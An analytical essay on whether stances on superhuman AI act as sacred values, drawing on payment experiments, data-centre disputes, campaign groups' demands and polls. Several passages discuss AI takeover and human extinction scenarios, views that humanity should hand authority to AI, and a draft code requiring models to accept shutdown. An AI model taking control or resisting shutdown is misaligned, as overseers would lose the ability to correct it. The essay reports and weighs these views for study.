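The closest earlier test is *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), by the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee. In 1993 they surveyed 305 people in central Switzerland, where the village of Wolfenschiessen was a possible site for storing radioactive waste. When interviewers asked whether they would accept the facility in their community, 50.8% said yes. The interviewers then asked the same people to suppose that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident of the host community, in amounts from $2,175 to $6,525 a year, and support fell to 24.6%. The interviewers raised the offer for people who said no, and only one accepted.

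Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents were willing to take the waste out of civic duty, since it had to go somewhere, and that payment undermined this motive. Economists call this "crowding out". This effect differs from the backfire among absolutists, who opposed a deal from the start and became angrier. In Switzerland, about 80 of the roughly 155 people who supported the store changed their minds when offered payment. They can't have regarded keeping the waste out as sacred, because they had just agreed to accept it.

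Everyone answered the unpaid question first, and no separate group heard the question twice without any mention of money. Some people may have changed their answer because the second question prompted them to think again, or because they took a large payment as a sign that the store was dangerous. The offers were also hypothetical, although the decision about the site was real.

Two other studies of unwanted facilities do not show support collapsing as it did in Switzerland. Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling reported in 1990 that offering Nevadans tax rebates made little difference to their views on a nuclear-waste store at Yucca Mountain. In *Compensating for Public Harms* (2002), Carol Mansfield, George Van Houtven and Joel Huber found that people tended to prefer public goods to cash as compensation for harm to a community. That finding counts in favour of Saline's recreation centre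 over Hazle's cheques.

A payment can crowd out a sense of duty only if people already have one. Few Hazle residents are likely to feel a civic duty to host a data centre for Amazon, so the $10,000 may have had little sense of duty to undermine. Residents could come to feel such a duty if they agreed with Trump that the projects are needed for American dominance in AI.

No published survey experiment appears to have varied the payment for hosting a data centre. An experiment could randomly offer residents nothing, $10,000, $50,000, a local tax cut of the same value, or a guarantee on the price of their home. If support fell as the cash offer grew but rose with the guarantee, residents' opposition would be better explained by the cash insulting them than by the offer being too low.

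### Signs of a sacred value, and what they say about superhuman AI

Huddleston and Bare come closest to showing the first of the four signs of a sacred value, refusing all trade-offs, but we know only that they turned down $26 million. The evidence on the other three signs is thinner. NorthPoint promised that the data centre would use no local drinking water and that noise at its boundary would be no louder than a dishwasher. Opponents who still object may be ignoring changed facts or may not believe the promises.

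NorthPoint also made its offer more than five times larger between May and June, but nobody measured residents' feelings before and after, so we can't tell whether the bigger sum caused more anger. The company also offered to conserve two acres of forest for every acre it cleared, which would trade one sacred thing for another. Fasnacht, who says the land was supposed to be "pristine forest forever", might find that offer easier to consider than money, but the reports don't record his opinion.

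Even if we had strong evidence that residents held a forest sacred, we would learn little from it about disputes over superhuman AI. The residents in these reports talk mostly about noise, water, house prices and land. Herzlich mentions a fear that faster progress in AI could wipe out jobs, but people can object to that likely consequence without wanting a ban. Moving the data centre 50 miles away would satisfy many of the neighbours, but not a campaigner who thinks superhuman AI could kill everyone.

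Local fights can still slow AI development. Between January and March 2026, local opponents stopped or delayed at least 75 data-centre projects, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by eNCA. Some campaigners against superhuman AI may join these fights for that reason, and no guarantee on house prices would satisfy them. But counting every vote against a data centre as a vote against superhuman AI would greatly exaggerate how many people oppose it.

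The Hazle offer does suggest that a national deal should avoid tying payment to approval. NorthPoint would pay only if its project went ahead, which made the grant easy to see as payment for consent. A dividend that the public received only if governments allowed superhuman AI would look like a bribe for the same reason. Sanders's proposed wealth fund would be harder to call a bribe, because the AI companies would owe the tax whether or not anyone agreed to let them build superhuman AI.

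## Would the organised camps trade anything for their position on superhuman AI?

Most of the organised opponents of superhuman AI have said what would make them drop their demand. The main exception is Stop AI, a small protest group that asks for a kind of proof no experiment could give. Prominent supporters of fast development have mostly named no conditions, so from their public statements they look less willing to bargain than the people who want a ban. Both sides talk about murder, extinction and God, but this is weak evidence that they hold anything sacred, because much of that language follows from what they expect AI to do and some is meant to win support. The clearest refusals to trade are about which decisions people should never hand to a machine, which is a narrower question than whether to build superhuman AI.

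### Bans that could end

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition that would last until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, told the Future of Life Institute that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a request for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. Another signer, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, described what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he would accept advancing toward it if that could be done safely.

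Other signers raised objections that are harder to answer. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. If he's right, scientists can never agree that it is controllable, and the prohibition would last forever. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating such machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral" as well as "completely unnecessary". Evidence of safety would answer the complaint about danger but perhaps not the one about immorality. So the signers include some who want proof of safety and others who may want the project stopped regardless, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many are in each group.

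Public support is the condition that money might affect. A company could try to win people over with a dividend, and signers who meant the condition literally would have to count the support it gained. No payment could produce an honest scientific consensus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, have some of the bleakest expectations of anyone in the dispute. Yet in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they write that "humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday". They say they care about the welfare of all minds, including ones that run on transistors, and that a civilisation locked forever into the values of the 21st century would be "outright dystopian". They object to building superintelligence now, before people understand it far better, because they think it would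 very probably kill everyone.

Their policy proposals include the same condition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have states prevent superintelligence "under present conditions". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, has published a longer plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training until development could proceed without these risks, while people kept using today's safe applications. According to MIRI's *Summary*, states could use narrow cyber and military operations against a facility developing superintelligence if nothing else had worked.

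The planners' readiness to bomb a data centre shows how much harm they expect, but they would still lift the ban if the danger went away. Their condition for lifting it is too vague. A government couldn't tell from "massively improve our understanding" when it had learned enough, and a company could reasonably suspect that the government would never decide it had.

PauseAI (2024), an international protest group, asked for a global halt to training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2025) added the word "temporary". The halt would not cover narrow systems, such as software that diagnoses cancer from images. The group uses the word "never" only for the case in which researchers find the safety problem unsolvable.

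PauseAI would still demand democratic control even if superhuman AI were perfectly safe, because the group thinks the technology is too powerful for one company or country to control. The companies could meet that demand only by giving up power. That is a lot to ask, but negotiators can divide power in many ways, such as through votes, vetoes and inspections.

Campaigners who will argue about where the burden of proof should lie are already bargaining over terms. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* announces another proposal, a treaty under which governments would pause AI only when their safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. This reverses the burden of proof in PauseAI's proposal, which would stop development until somebody shows that it's safe.

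### A condition nobody can meet

Stop AI grew out of PauseAI. Two activists who met through PauseAI wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI forbids. In 2024 they began organising in San Francisco. They wanted governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently.

In its written proposal, Stop AI rejects about the best offer anyone could make, a superhuman AI that might cure cancer and fix climate change. The group argues that building it for those benefits makes no sense without proof that it will stay safe forever, and that no experiment could provide that proof, "so we should never build it".

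Taken literally, this position is conditional, but the condition would rule out every technology, since nobody has experimental proof that a bridge or a vaccine will stay safe forever. It therefore can't be used to distinguish a safe AI from a dangerous one. Stop AI also wants a federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". Officials chosen for that belief would be especially unlikely to notice if someone solved the problem. The group has in effect decided in advance to dismiss evidence of progress on safety, which is close to the second sign of a sacred value, ignoring changed facts.

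The group writes in the proposal that it believes "human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". A harmless superhuman machine would violate that principle as much as a lethal one, so this line of the proposal doesn't depend on risk.

Elsewhere its members compare outcomes, which someone following a strict rule would not need to do. They would begin by destroying every model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about as many as GPT-4 took, and eventually lower the limit ten-trillion-fold, to 10¹². They admit that banning so many systems could make infrastructure collapse and would prefer to phase them out, but they consider a collapse better than extinction.

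Some members have made real sacrifices. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder who had already left the group, spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in September 2025. He had earlier gone without food for two weeks over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge to protest the Supreme Court's decision on abortion. His record is strong evidence that he will suffer for a cause. It is weaker evidence that he would refuse every trade, since in the surveys on guns and abortion, identity fusion predicted willingness to sacrifice better than sacred values did.

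Stop AI has also changed how it talks. Its members used to carry a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, who became leader in autumn 2025, thought that frightened people "just kind of shut down", and the group now says more about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons. Stop AI expelled a co-founder, who had seemed frustrated by the softer message, after he hit Hall in a dispute over the group's funds. The group still wants a permanent ban. Members evidently treat the slogans as tools they can replace with better ones.

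Members may not all want the ban for the same reason. Wynd Kaufmyn, who sits on the leadership council, told Morgan that for her the campaign is "really about being anti-establishment". She wants companies to stop building dangerous technology "when we are telling them not to". A public veto might satisfy her even if it didn't satisfy someone who thinks AI will kill everybody. At a vigil in late 2025, a speaker prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives "sacred and important too". If members hold human life sacred, rather than the ban itself, they could in principle accept another way of protecting it.

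### Priests and pastors

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, signed the petition and has explained his reasons. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he writes of "sacred boundaries regarding life and death that must not be crossed". He argues that machines must never make lethal decisions, whether in war, criminal justice or healthcare, and offers no exception for machines that make fewer mistakes than humans.

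He is more flexible about building superintelligence than about lethal decisions, on which he takes an absolute position in the same essay. He wants the petition's two conditions met before anyone builds it: a verified scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and clear public consent. People in the nine-country survey who objected on principle to autonomous weapons were similarly selective.

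Benanti's theology may make superhuman AI less offensive to him. He regards human intelligence as sacred because it belongs to the soul, and says that an algorithm "cannot possess the breath of life". On that view, a machine couldn't take humanity's place before God merely by being better at mathematics, and he worries instead that people might obey it.

He is an adviser, and his essay isn't church doctrine. But the Vatican has long preferred conversation to condemnation. Since 2016 it has held the Minerva Dialogues, yearly closed-door meetings with technologists in Rome, as Religion Watch's *Catholicism’s global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?* recounts. These meetings suggest that the Vatican doesn't consider the whole project a sacrilege.

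No single authority speaks for American Protestants. In June 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant body, passed a resolution that traces human worth to people's creation in the image of God, according to Mind Matters (2026). On that view, human dignity doesn't depend on what machines can do, but this doesn't settle whether anyone should build superhuman AI.

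Others sound less open to compromise. Higgins (2026) visited a congregation of about 150 in Orangeburg, South Carolina, for the Wall Street Journal article *AI Has a God Problem*. Its pastor, Joseph Hutchinson, preached from the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". He told Higgins that in some 50 years of preaching, he had heard more anxiety about AI than about wars or the economy.

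If the objection is that superhuman AI would be a rival to God, neither safety tests nor money would resolve it. But Hutchinson was answering his congregation's questions about the end times in a sermon, not making a policy demand. Someone who believes Revelation is coming true may not expect Congress to prevent it. Higgins thinks Christians will mostly try to make AI benefit everyone instead of a few billionaires, and companies could meet much of that demand with money.

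Some of the builders use religious language too. Creative Good (2026) quotes a New York Times report from May 2026 in which the head of an AI company said people in San Francisco talk matter-of-factly about building "a machine God". Guests at a mansion used for AI gatherings doubted that Pope Leo's new encyclical would have much effect on Silicon Valley, and wondered if the Vatican might use AI to "create a New Jerusalem". Pastors can criticise such remarks in sermons, but the remarks don't show what the speakers would give up to build superhuman AI. Founders who need investors also have reason to describe their product in grand terms.

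### Slowing down as murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the best-known case for speed, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them "is a form of murder". That would make almost any deal for slower development a taboo trade-off. He calls the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until there is evidence that it is safe, "deeply immoral". He also lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the labels of what he describes as a six-decade campaign against technology. He does not say what evidence would justify a delay.

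Andreessen's accusation of murder still rests on a forecast that AI will prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. If he came to believe that haste would kill more people than it saved, he would have to support slowing down by the same argument. He says he believes in "testing ideas empirically", and he quotes with approval the physicist Richard Feynman's dislike of "answers that can't be questioned". It is hard to know whether he would test and question his own answer on AI. His firm invests in technology companies, so refusing a slowdown costs him nothing and may earn him a great deal.

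Several signers of the petition want developers to keep building narrower tools that cure diseases, but not to build superintelligence. Andreessen wrote his manifesto two years before the petition and treats AI as a single "universal problem solver", so it is unclear from the manifesto whether he would accept narrower tools alone.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats faster technological progress as good in itself, goes further. Its best-known advocate is Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos and whom Andreessen lists first among his "patron saints". In its founding notes, published in 2022, the movement disclaims any special loyalty to biological life. Andreessen differs on this point, insisting that humans "will always be the masters of technology".

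A few distinguished figures have said openly that machines might deserve to replace us. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by rewarding it). Sutton asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, then said, "is it so bad?" They also cite a New York Times report that Google co-founder Larry Page, in an argument, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

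For anyone who really holds this view, proof that superhuman AI would cause human extinction would not be decisive. No other position in the dispute depends so little on the consequence most people care about. But the quotations come from opponents, who had every reason to choose the most alarming ones, and Sutton was inviting people to consider a possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave the galaxies "empty and lifeless", perhaps without any conscious being to enjoy them. If Sutton accepted that and then wanted to wait, that would suggest his view rests on a hope about what AI successors will be like, and better evidence could change it.

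### China and the Antichrist

Andreessen also warns that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". In American politics, the rival is usually China, and people who make this argument often treat losing the AI race as unthinkable.

They fear that only one side will stop. PauseAI accepts much of this reasoning and concedes that countries won't give up a competitive advantage for long unless their rivals do the same, so it wants a global pause. MIRI's plan assumes that Washington and Beijing don't trust each other, so inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. A person worried only about China should prefer a verified halt on both sides to a race that China might win. Anyone who accepted that the inspections would work and still refused the halt must have a reason other than China.

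Stop AI has a weaker argument here. It plans to win in the United States first and then help people in China and Russia resist their governments. The group cites a 2023 poll in which 67% of Americans favoured limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China. The poll shows that many Americans would accept that risk, but their willingness doesn't reduce it.

The investor Peter Thiel has a different objection, which a treaty with China would strengthen. In four lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he argued that the Antichrist of our time would rise to power by promising to protect people from dangers such as AI. According to recordings described in the Washington Post, he said that such a figure would want to stop all science, and he gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of the type. Thiel's great fear is a single world government, and an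 agency with the power to inspect every data centre on Earth would look to him like the beginning of one, even though it would ease an American hawk's worries.

Thiel's language is overtly religious, but he also takes seriously the possibility of technology bringing about Armageddon, and he has spoken of looking for a path between the two disasters. That makes the choice tragic in Tetlock's sense, meaning that it sets one sacred value against another, and people do make such choices.

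### Who should be in charge?

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies quarrelled publicly over whether people should hand decisions to superhuman AI at all, but none proposed to stop building it.

In the Axios report *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) says that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems and often think it should. They reason that once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to driving, which they think people should mostly give up once self-driving cars are safer. Dario Amodei has said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society will want to turn decisions over to AI. He has also argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy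 them first.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wants people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, cited the Book of Genesis, where God gives humanity dominion over the Earth, and added, "not to robots, not to agents." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

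Amodei's position is less one-sided than his critics suggest. He expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge" even when a machine would decide better, which means he values human control for its own sake. He and his rivals may therefore differ mainly over how much they would give up to keep it. Benanti, by contrast, would never let a machine make the life-and-death decisions that Amodei thinks society should consider delegating, and it's difficult to see what either could offer the other.

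To find out whether Wang and Altman hold human control sacred, someone would have to ask them about a particular case. If an AI system ran intensive-care wards and fewer patients died than under human doctors, would they still insist that a doctor overrule it? A chief executive risks very little by making general statements in favour of human agency. Mills also reports that some AI leaders privately worry that talk of a handover is adding to the public backlash, which gives them a commercial motive to disown it.

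Microsoft has partly written the principle down in a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This strict ranking has the same structure as a protected value, because no gain in capability can make up for a loss of control. However, the code restrains the models, not the company. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It planned to revise the draft before applying it in 2027, so the ranking isn't sacred yet.

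Refusing to give up human control rules out ever building superhuman AI only if, as Fry says, nobody could control it. Someone who agrees with Altman that people can keep their agency could also refuse to give up control and still support building it as fast as possible.

### Money on the table

Nobody appears to have offered the campaigners money or shares in return for dropping their demands, so the third sign, anger at an offer, is hard to check for. The closest thing to such an offer is a set of proposals to share the profits from AI with everyone.

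Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* offered the public a share of the wealth from AI. Large companies would pay 2.5% of their value each year in shares, landowners would pay a similar tax, and every American adult would receive a payment that he thought might reach $13,500 a year within a decade. Bernie Sanders's wealth fund has a similar aim, but Sanders also wants to ban superhuman AI, so he clearly wouldn't consent to it in exchange for the fund.

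The angriest response to the idea of regular payments comes from Andreessen, who supports building superhuman AI. He writes that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would "turn people into zoo animals to be farmed by the state", and argues that people are meant to be useful and proud. Stop AI, on the other side, makes nearly the same complaint when it warns that people who enjoy their jobs will lose their purpose in life if AI takes those jobs. A dividend would replace their wages but not their purpose. Andreessen's anger isn't a backfire effect, though, because nobody had offered the payment in exchange for anything he holds dear, and he supports welfare for the vulnerable.

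Writers have received actual offers for the use of their books in training AI. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins asked some authors to license a book to a technology company for $2,500. Daniel Kibblesmith, a comedy writer, posted the offer online and called it "abominable". Although that sounds like a sacred value, he also wrote that he would probably do it for a billion dollars, or for enough money never to work again, since the technology was meant to put him out of work. He was joking, but he was also comparing the fee with the income he expected to lose, and the fee was far too small.

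A much larger payment followed in 2025, when Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles. Many authors welcomed the settlement. The journalist John Carreyrou and several other writers opted out and sued Anthropic and five other companies. They complained that $3,000 was only 2% of the legal maximum of $150,000 per book, which is an objection to the amount rather than to putting a price on their work.

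The settlement compensated authors for past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training, which may have made it easier to accept. Neither the settlement nor the HarperCollins offer is much evidence of authors' views on superhuman AI, since an author can take the money and still want to stop it from being built.

### Why did both sides sign a statement against Anthropic?

On 18 November 2026, a group of public figures accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and rejects its "reckless attempt to amass power". The signers include Soares and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, as well as Verdon and George Hotz, an engineer who runs his own AI hardware company. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, singled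 out Verdon's signature because his movement wants AI to go faster.

People who disagree completely about whether anyone should build superhuman AI could sign the text because it doesn't address that question. Soares can object to Anthropic racing at all, and Verdon can object that it has "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The psychologist Steven Pinker also signed, and five days later he published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long attack on forecasts of AI doom. He singled out the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

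Hypocrisy is enough to explain the signers' anger that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors". Their complaint does resemble outrage at a taboo trade-off, because it accuses Anthropic of selling something that shouldn't be for sale. But a customer would be just as annoyed by a butcher who falsely advertised organic meat, even though nobody holds organic meat sacred.

The timing also suggests that the campaign had a practical purpose. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day and raised more than $81 billion. It also reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November and that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led the effort, though the center's own press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes it only as joining a coalition.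 The statement is good evidence that safety campaigners and accelerationists can work together against a shared opponent. But neither group had to give up anything to sign, so the signatures don't show whether they could strike a deal with each other.

### Belief, advocacy or something sacred?

The table sets out what each party wants, what it says would change its mind, and which of the four signs it shows.

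| Party | Demand | What would change it | Signs of a sacred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 petition | Prohibit superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | None in the text, though some signers call building it immoral |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Halt development worldwide | Far better understanding of how to build it safely | Refuse trades for now |
| PauseAI | Pause the most powerful general AI | Known safety methods and democratic control | Refuses trades for now |
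| Stop AI | Ban it permanently | Proof of safety forever, which it considers impossible | Refuses all trades and discounts new evidence in advance |
| Benanti | Oversee superintelligence, and keep lethal decisions human | Consensus and consent, for superintelligence only | Refuses all trades on lethal decisions |
| Andreessen | No slowing of AI | Nothing stated | Refuses trades and is angry at the idea of a basic income |
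| Sutton and Page | Accept machine successors | Nothing stated | Possibly unmoved by human extinction |
| Thiel | No world authority over technology | Nothing stated | Weighs one ultimate evil against another |
| Wang and Altman | Build it, with people in charge | Nothing stated | Absolute wording that nobody has tested |

High estimates of risk explain much of the refusal to accept money now. By the arithmetic of the earlier example, even Alexander's lower figure of one in five implies compensation of $16,000 trillion. But high estimates don't explain why some people say "never". Yudkowsky and Soares think doom is far more likely than Alexander does, and they still want humanity to build superintelligence one day. Stop AI differs from them mainly in believing that nobody will ever be able to control it. That is also a belief about facts, even if the group has made it nearly impossible to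 disprove. The group's opposition would look more like a sacred value if a member came to believe that control was possible and still opposed building superintelligence because human thought should always come first.

Advocacy explains some of the rest. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but in the poll behind the claim, 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% would include people who wanted fast development with a few rules and people with no opinion. Campaigners who call a conditional pause a prohibition, or a delay murder, are choosing words to move their audience. They may believe what they say, but their wording is poor evidence of what they would settle for.

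The rows where a party has stated no condition are weak evidence that it would refuse any trade. A trade union that published the lowest wage it would accept would get exactly that wage, and Andreessen has no reason to announce how long a delay he would accept. The opponents who have named conditions have weakened their bargaining position, which makes those conditions more believable. They have also given AI companies a target, and if the companies produced strong evidence of safety and control, the opponents' responses would show which of them had meant what they said.

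## Are positions on AI hardening over time?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2022, but almost all of the increase came in a single year. AI also mattered more in the 2026 elections than in earlier ones. Neither trend shows that positions are becoming sacred, because people can worry more about an issue, or let it decide their vote more often, and still be willing to bargain over it. To detect hardening of that kind, pollsters would have to ask repeatedly whether any benefit could change people's minds, and none appears to have done so about AI. Some of the conditions that may make a value sacred are present, though there is less evidence about how values become sacred than there is that material offers backfire.

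### Threat and ritual

A value can become sacred quickly. Gandhi made salt sacred during his campaign against British rule in India, and Iran's nuclear programme has become sacred to a minority of Iranians. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) proposes that this happens when a group feels threatened and brings the disputed thing into its religious rituals.

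Researchers first asked 334 Americans to choose between opposing statements on 31 topics and say whether they would switch sides for any amount of money. People who prayed and attended services more often refused more of these trades, even on topics unrelated to religion. But the correlation was only 0.10, so religious practice accounted for about 1% of the variation in refusals.

The second study was an experiment with 56 people in New York. Some answered questions about their religious practice before going through a list of 20 values, and others answered them afterwards. Those asked about religion first treated an average of 15.85 values as sacred, compared with 13.50 for the rest. The result is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.033, or about 0.07 two-tailed).

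The third study followed 600 young Palestinians. Between 2006 and 2008, researchers asked them how often they prayed and went to a mosque, and whether Palestinians "must always be fearful of danger". In 2011 the researchers asked them whether any benefit could justify giving up East Jerusalem. The published coefficients imply the following shares of absolutists, where "more" and "less" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

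| | Less observant | More observant |
|---|---|---|
| Saw less danger | 88% | 84% |
| Saw more danger | 88% | 96% |

Sheikh and colleagues found that religious practice was associated with absolutism only among people who felt threatened. The pattern was similar but weaker for the right of return, and they found no such pattern for recognition of Israel. They measured sacred values only once, at the end, so the study can't show that anyone's position hardened.

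Many Americans do see AI as a threat. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). However, the Palestinians felt threatened by another group, while an AI that killed everyone would threaten all groups. The parallel would be closer if people came to see AI as something that China, or the other political party, was doing to them. Ritual is also mostly missing. The nearest examples are a few sermons and Stop AI's vigil, which is very different from daily prayer.

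Thinking about death may have an effect of its own. In *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, Hirschberger, Pyszczynski and Ein-Dor (2015) asked 209 Israeli students to write about either their own death or severe pain, then read about a missile attack from Gaza. When the attack had killed many people, students who had written about death agreed more strongly than those who had written about pain that a military strike would be just, but not that it would work. When the attack had killed nobody, writing about death made no difference.

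Warnings about extinction also remind people of death, which could shift the argument over AI from which policies would work to who deserves punishment. But the students were judging revenge for an attack, and the researchers didn't ask them whether they would refuse a trade.

### Being left out

Another possible cause is social exclusion. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* (Pretus, Hamid and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona. About half (267) said they would take part in or support violence for causes that jihadist groups promote, and 38 of those agreed to a brain scan.

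Before the scan, each man played a two-minute online game of catch with three players who had Spanish names but were controlled by the software. Half the men got the ball only twice in 30 throws, while the other half got it a third of the time. Before and after the game, the researchers asked the men to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they were to fight and die for various values.

Before the game, average willingness to fight was 4.69 for sacred values and 3.33 for ordinary ones. Afterwards, the excluded men were more willing to fight for their ordinary values, but their willingness to fight for sacred values hardly changed. A brain area that earlier research had linked to recalling rules also responded more similarly to the two kinds of value. Pretus and colleagues call this a partial "sacralization effect".

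By the usual test, though, exclusion didn't make values sacred. Each man started with six values he was willing to trade. When the researchers offered the trades again, the excluded men refused an average of 1.54 and the others 1.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). Only 27 men took this second test, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

The men who had not been excluded also refused to trade about a fifth of the values they had been willing to trade earlier in the same session. The researchers didn't retest the sacred values, so we don't know how many of those the men would have become willing to trade. A survey that followed only people who started out flexible about AI could therefore appear to show hardening when the change was mostly inconsistent answering.

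Many people feel shut out of decisions about AI, including residents of Hazle Township. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". If the Barcelona result applies to people like these, being ignored could make them fight harder for ordinary demands, such as lower electricity bills, while they remained open to a deal. That would be a good reason to consult them early. But the Barcelona study covered 38 men chosen for their sympathy with violence, so it is weak evidence of how they would react.

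### A cause that holds a group together

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more general theory, which he has not tested experimentally. *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (Hanson, 2023) starts with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea that a shared view of something sacred binds a group together. Hanson adds that people think about distant things abstractly and about nearby things in detail. Because details cause disagreement, he argues, groups learn to see their sacred things as if from far away.

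The essay *Sacred values of future AIs* illustrates the theory with medicine. A sick person thinks about treatment in concrete detail, while a healthy friend has an idealised picture of it, so they may disagree about what it is worth. If both idealise it, they can agree, but they will probably make worse decisions because neither is checking whether the treatment works.

If Hanson is right, a camp whose position on AI was becoming sacred should talk about it more vaguely over time and avoid numbers, prices and awkward trade-offs. Andreessen's manifesto, with its "universal problem solver", fits that description. Many opponents of superhuman AI have done the opposite. MIRI has drafted a treaty that caps the scale of AI training, and even Stop AI specifies how much computing power it would allow. But the people who draft treaties may be unusual, and those who only sign petitions may think about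 the issue much more abstractly.

Hanson's theory needs better evidence. He began with 68 features that people associate with sacred things and looked for ideas that would explain them, so the theory's fit with most of them is not an independent test.

### Concern jumped once, then levelled off

Since 2022, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the results.

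| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally both | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points in the year after ChatGPT's launch and has barely moved since. AI became far more capable over the next three years, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to make the average American more worried. Young adults' concern, however, has kept rising. Pew also asked the question in 2021, with slightly different wording, and got almost the same result as in 2022.

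However, these figures don't show whether people's positions have hardened. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023, and who would now refuse any deal, would give the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, so it is a poor measure of views on superhuman AI.

Opposition can become less absolute as it grows. Suppose that half of the 38% who were more concerned in 2022 were absolutists, and that everyone who has joined the concerned group since is open to persuasion. Absolutists would still be 19% of the public, but their share of the concerned group would have fallen from 50% to 37%.

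Another Pew report suggests that many worried people hold conditional positions. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI being involved in things like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. Yet Americans were generally open to AI handling medical and administrative tasks if a human reviewed its work.

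### Are the parties moving apart?

In Pew's 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew's report on the survey, which Roser cites, is titled *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*, and the "now" implies that the gap is recent.

The gap is much larger on the speed of development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press. In that poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that the gap grew from 7 points to 22 over the summer. Trump has publicly opposed slowing down, so a question about speed may partly measure loyalty to him, although most Republicans disagreed with him.

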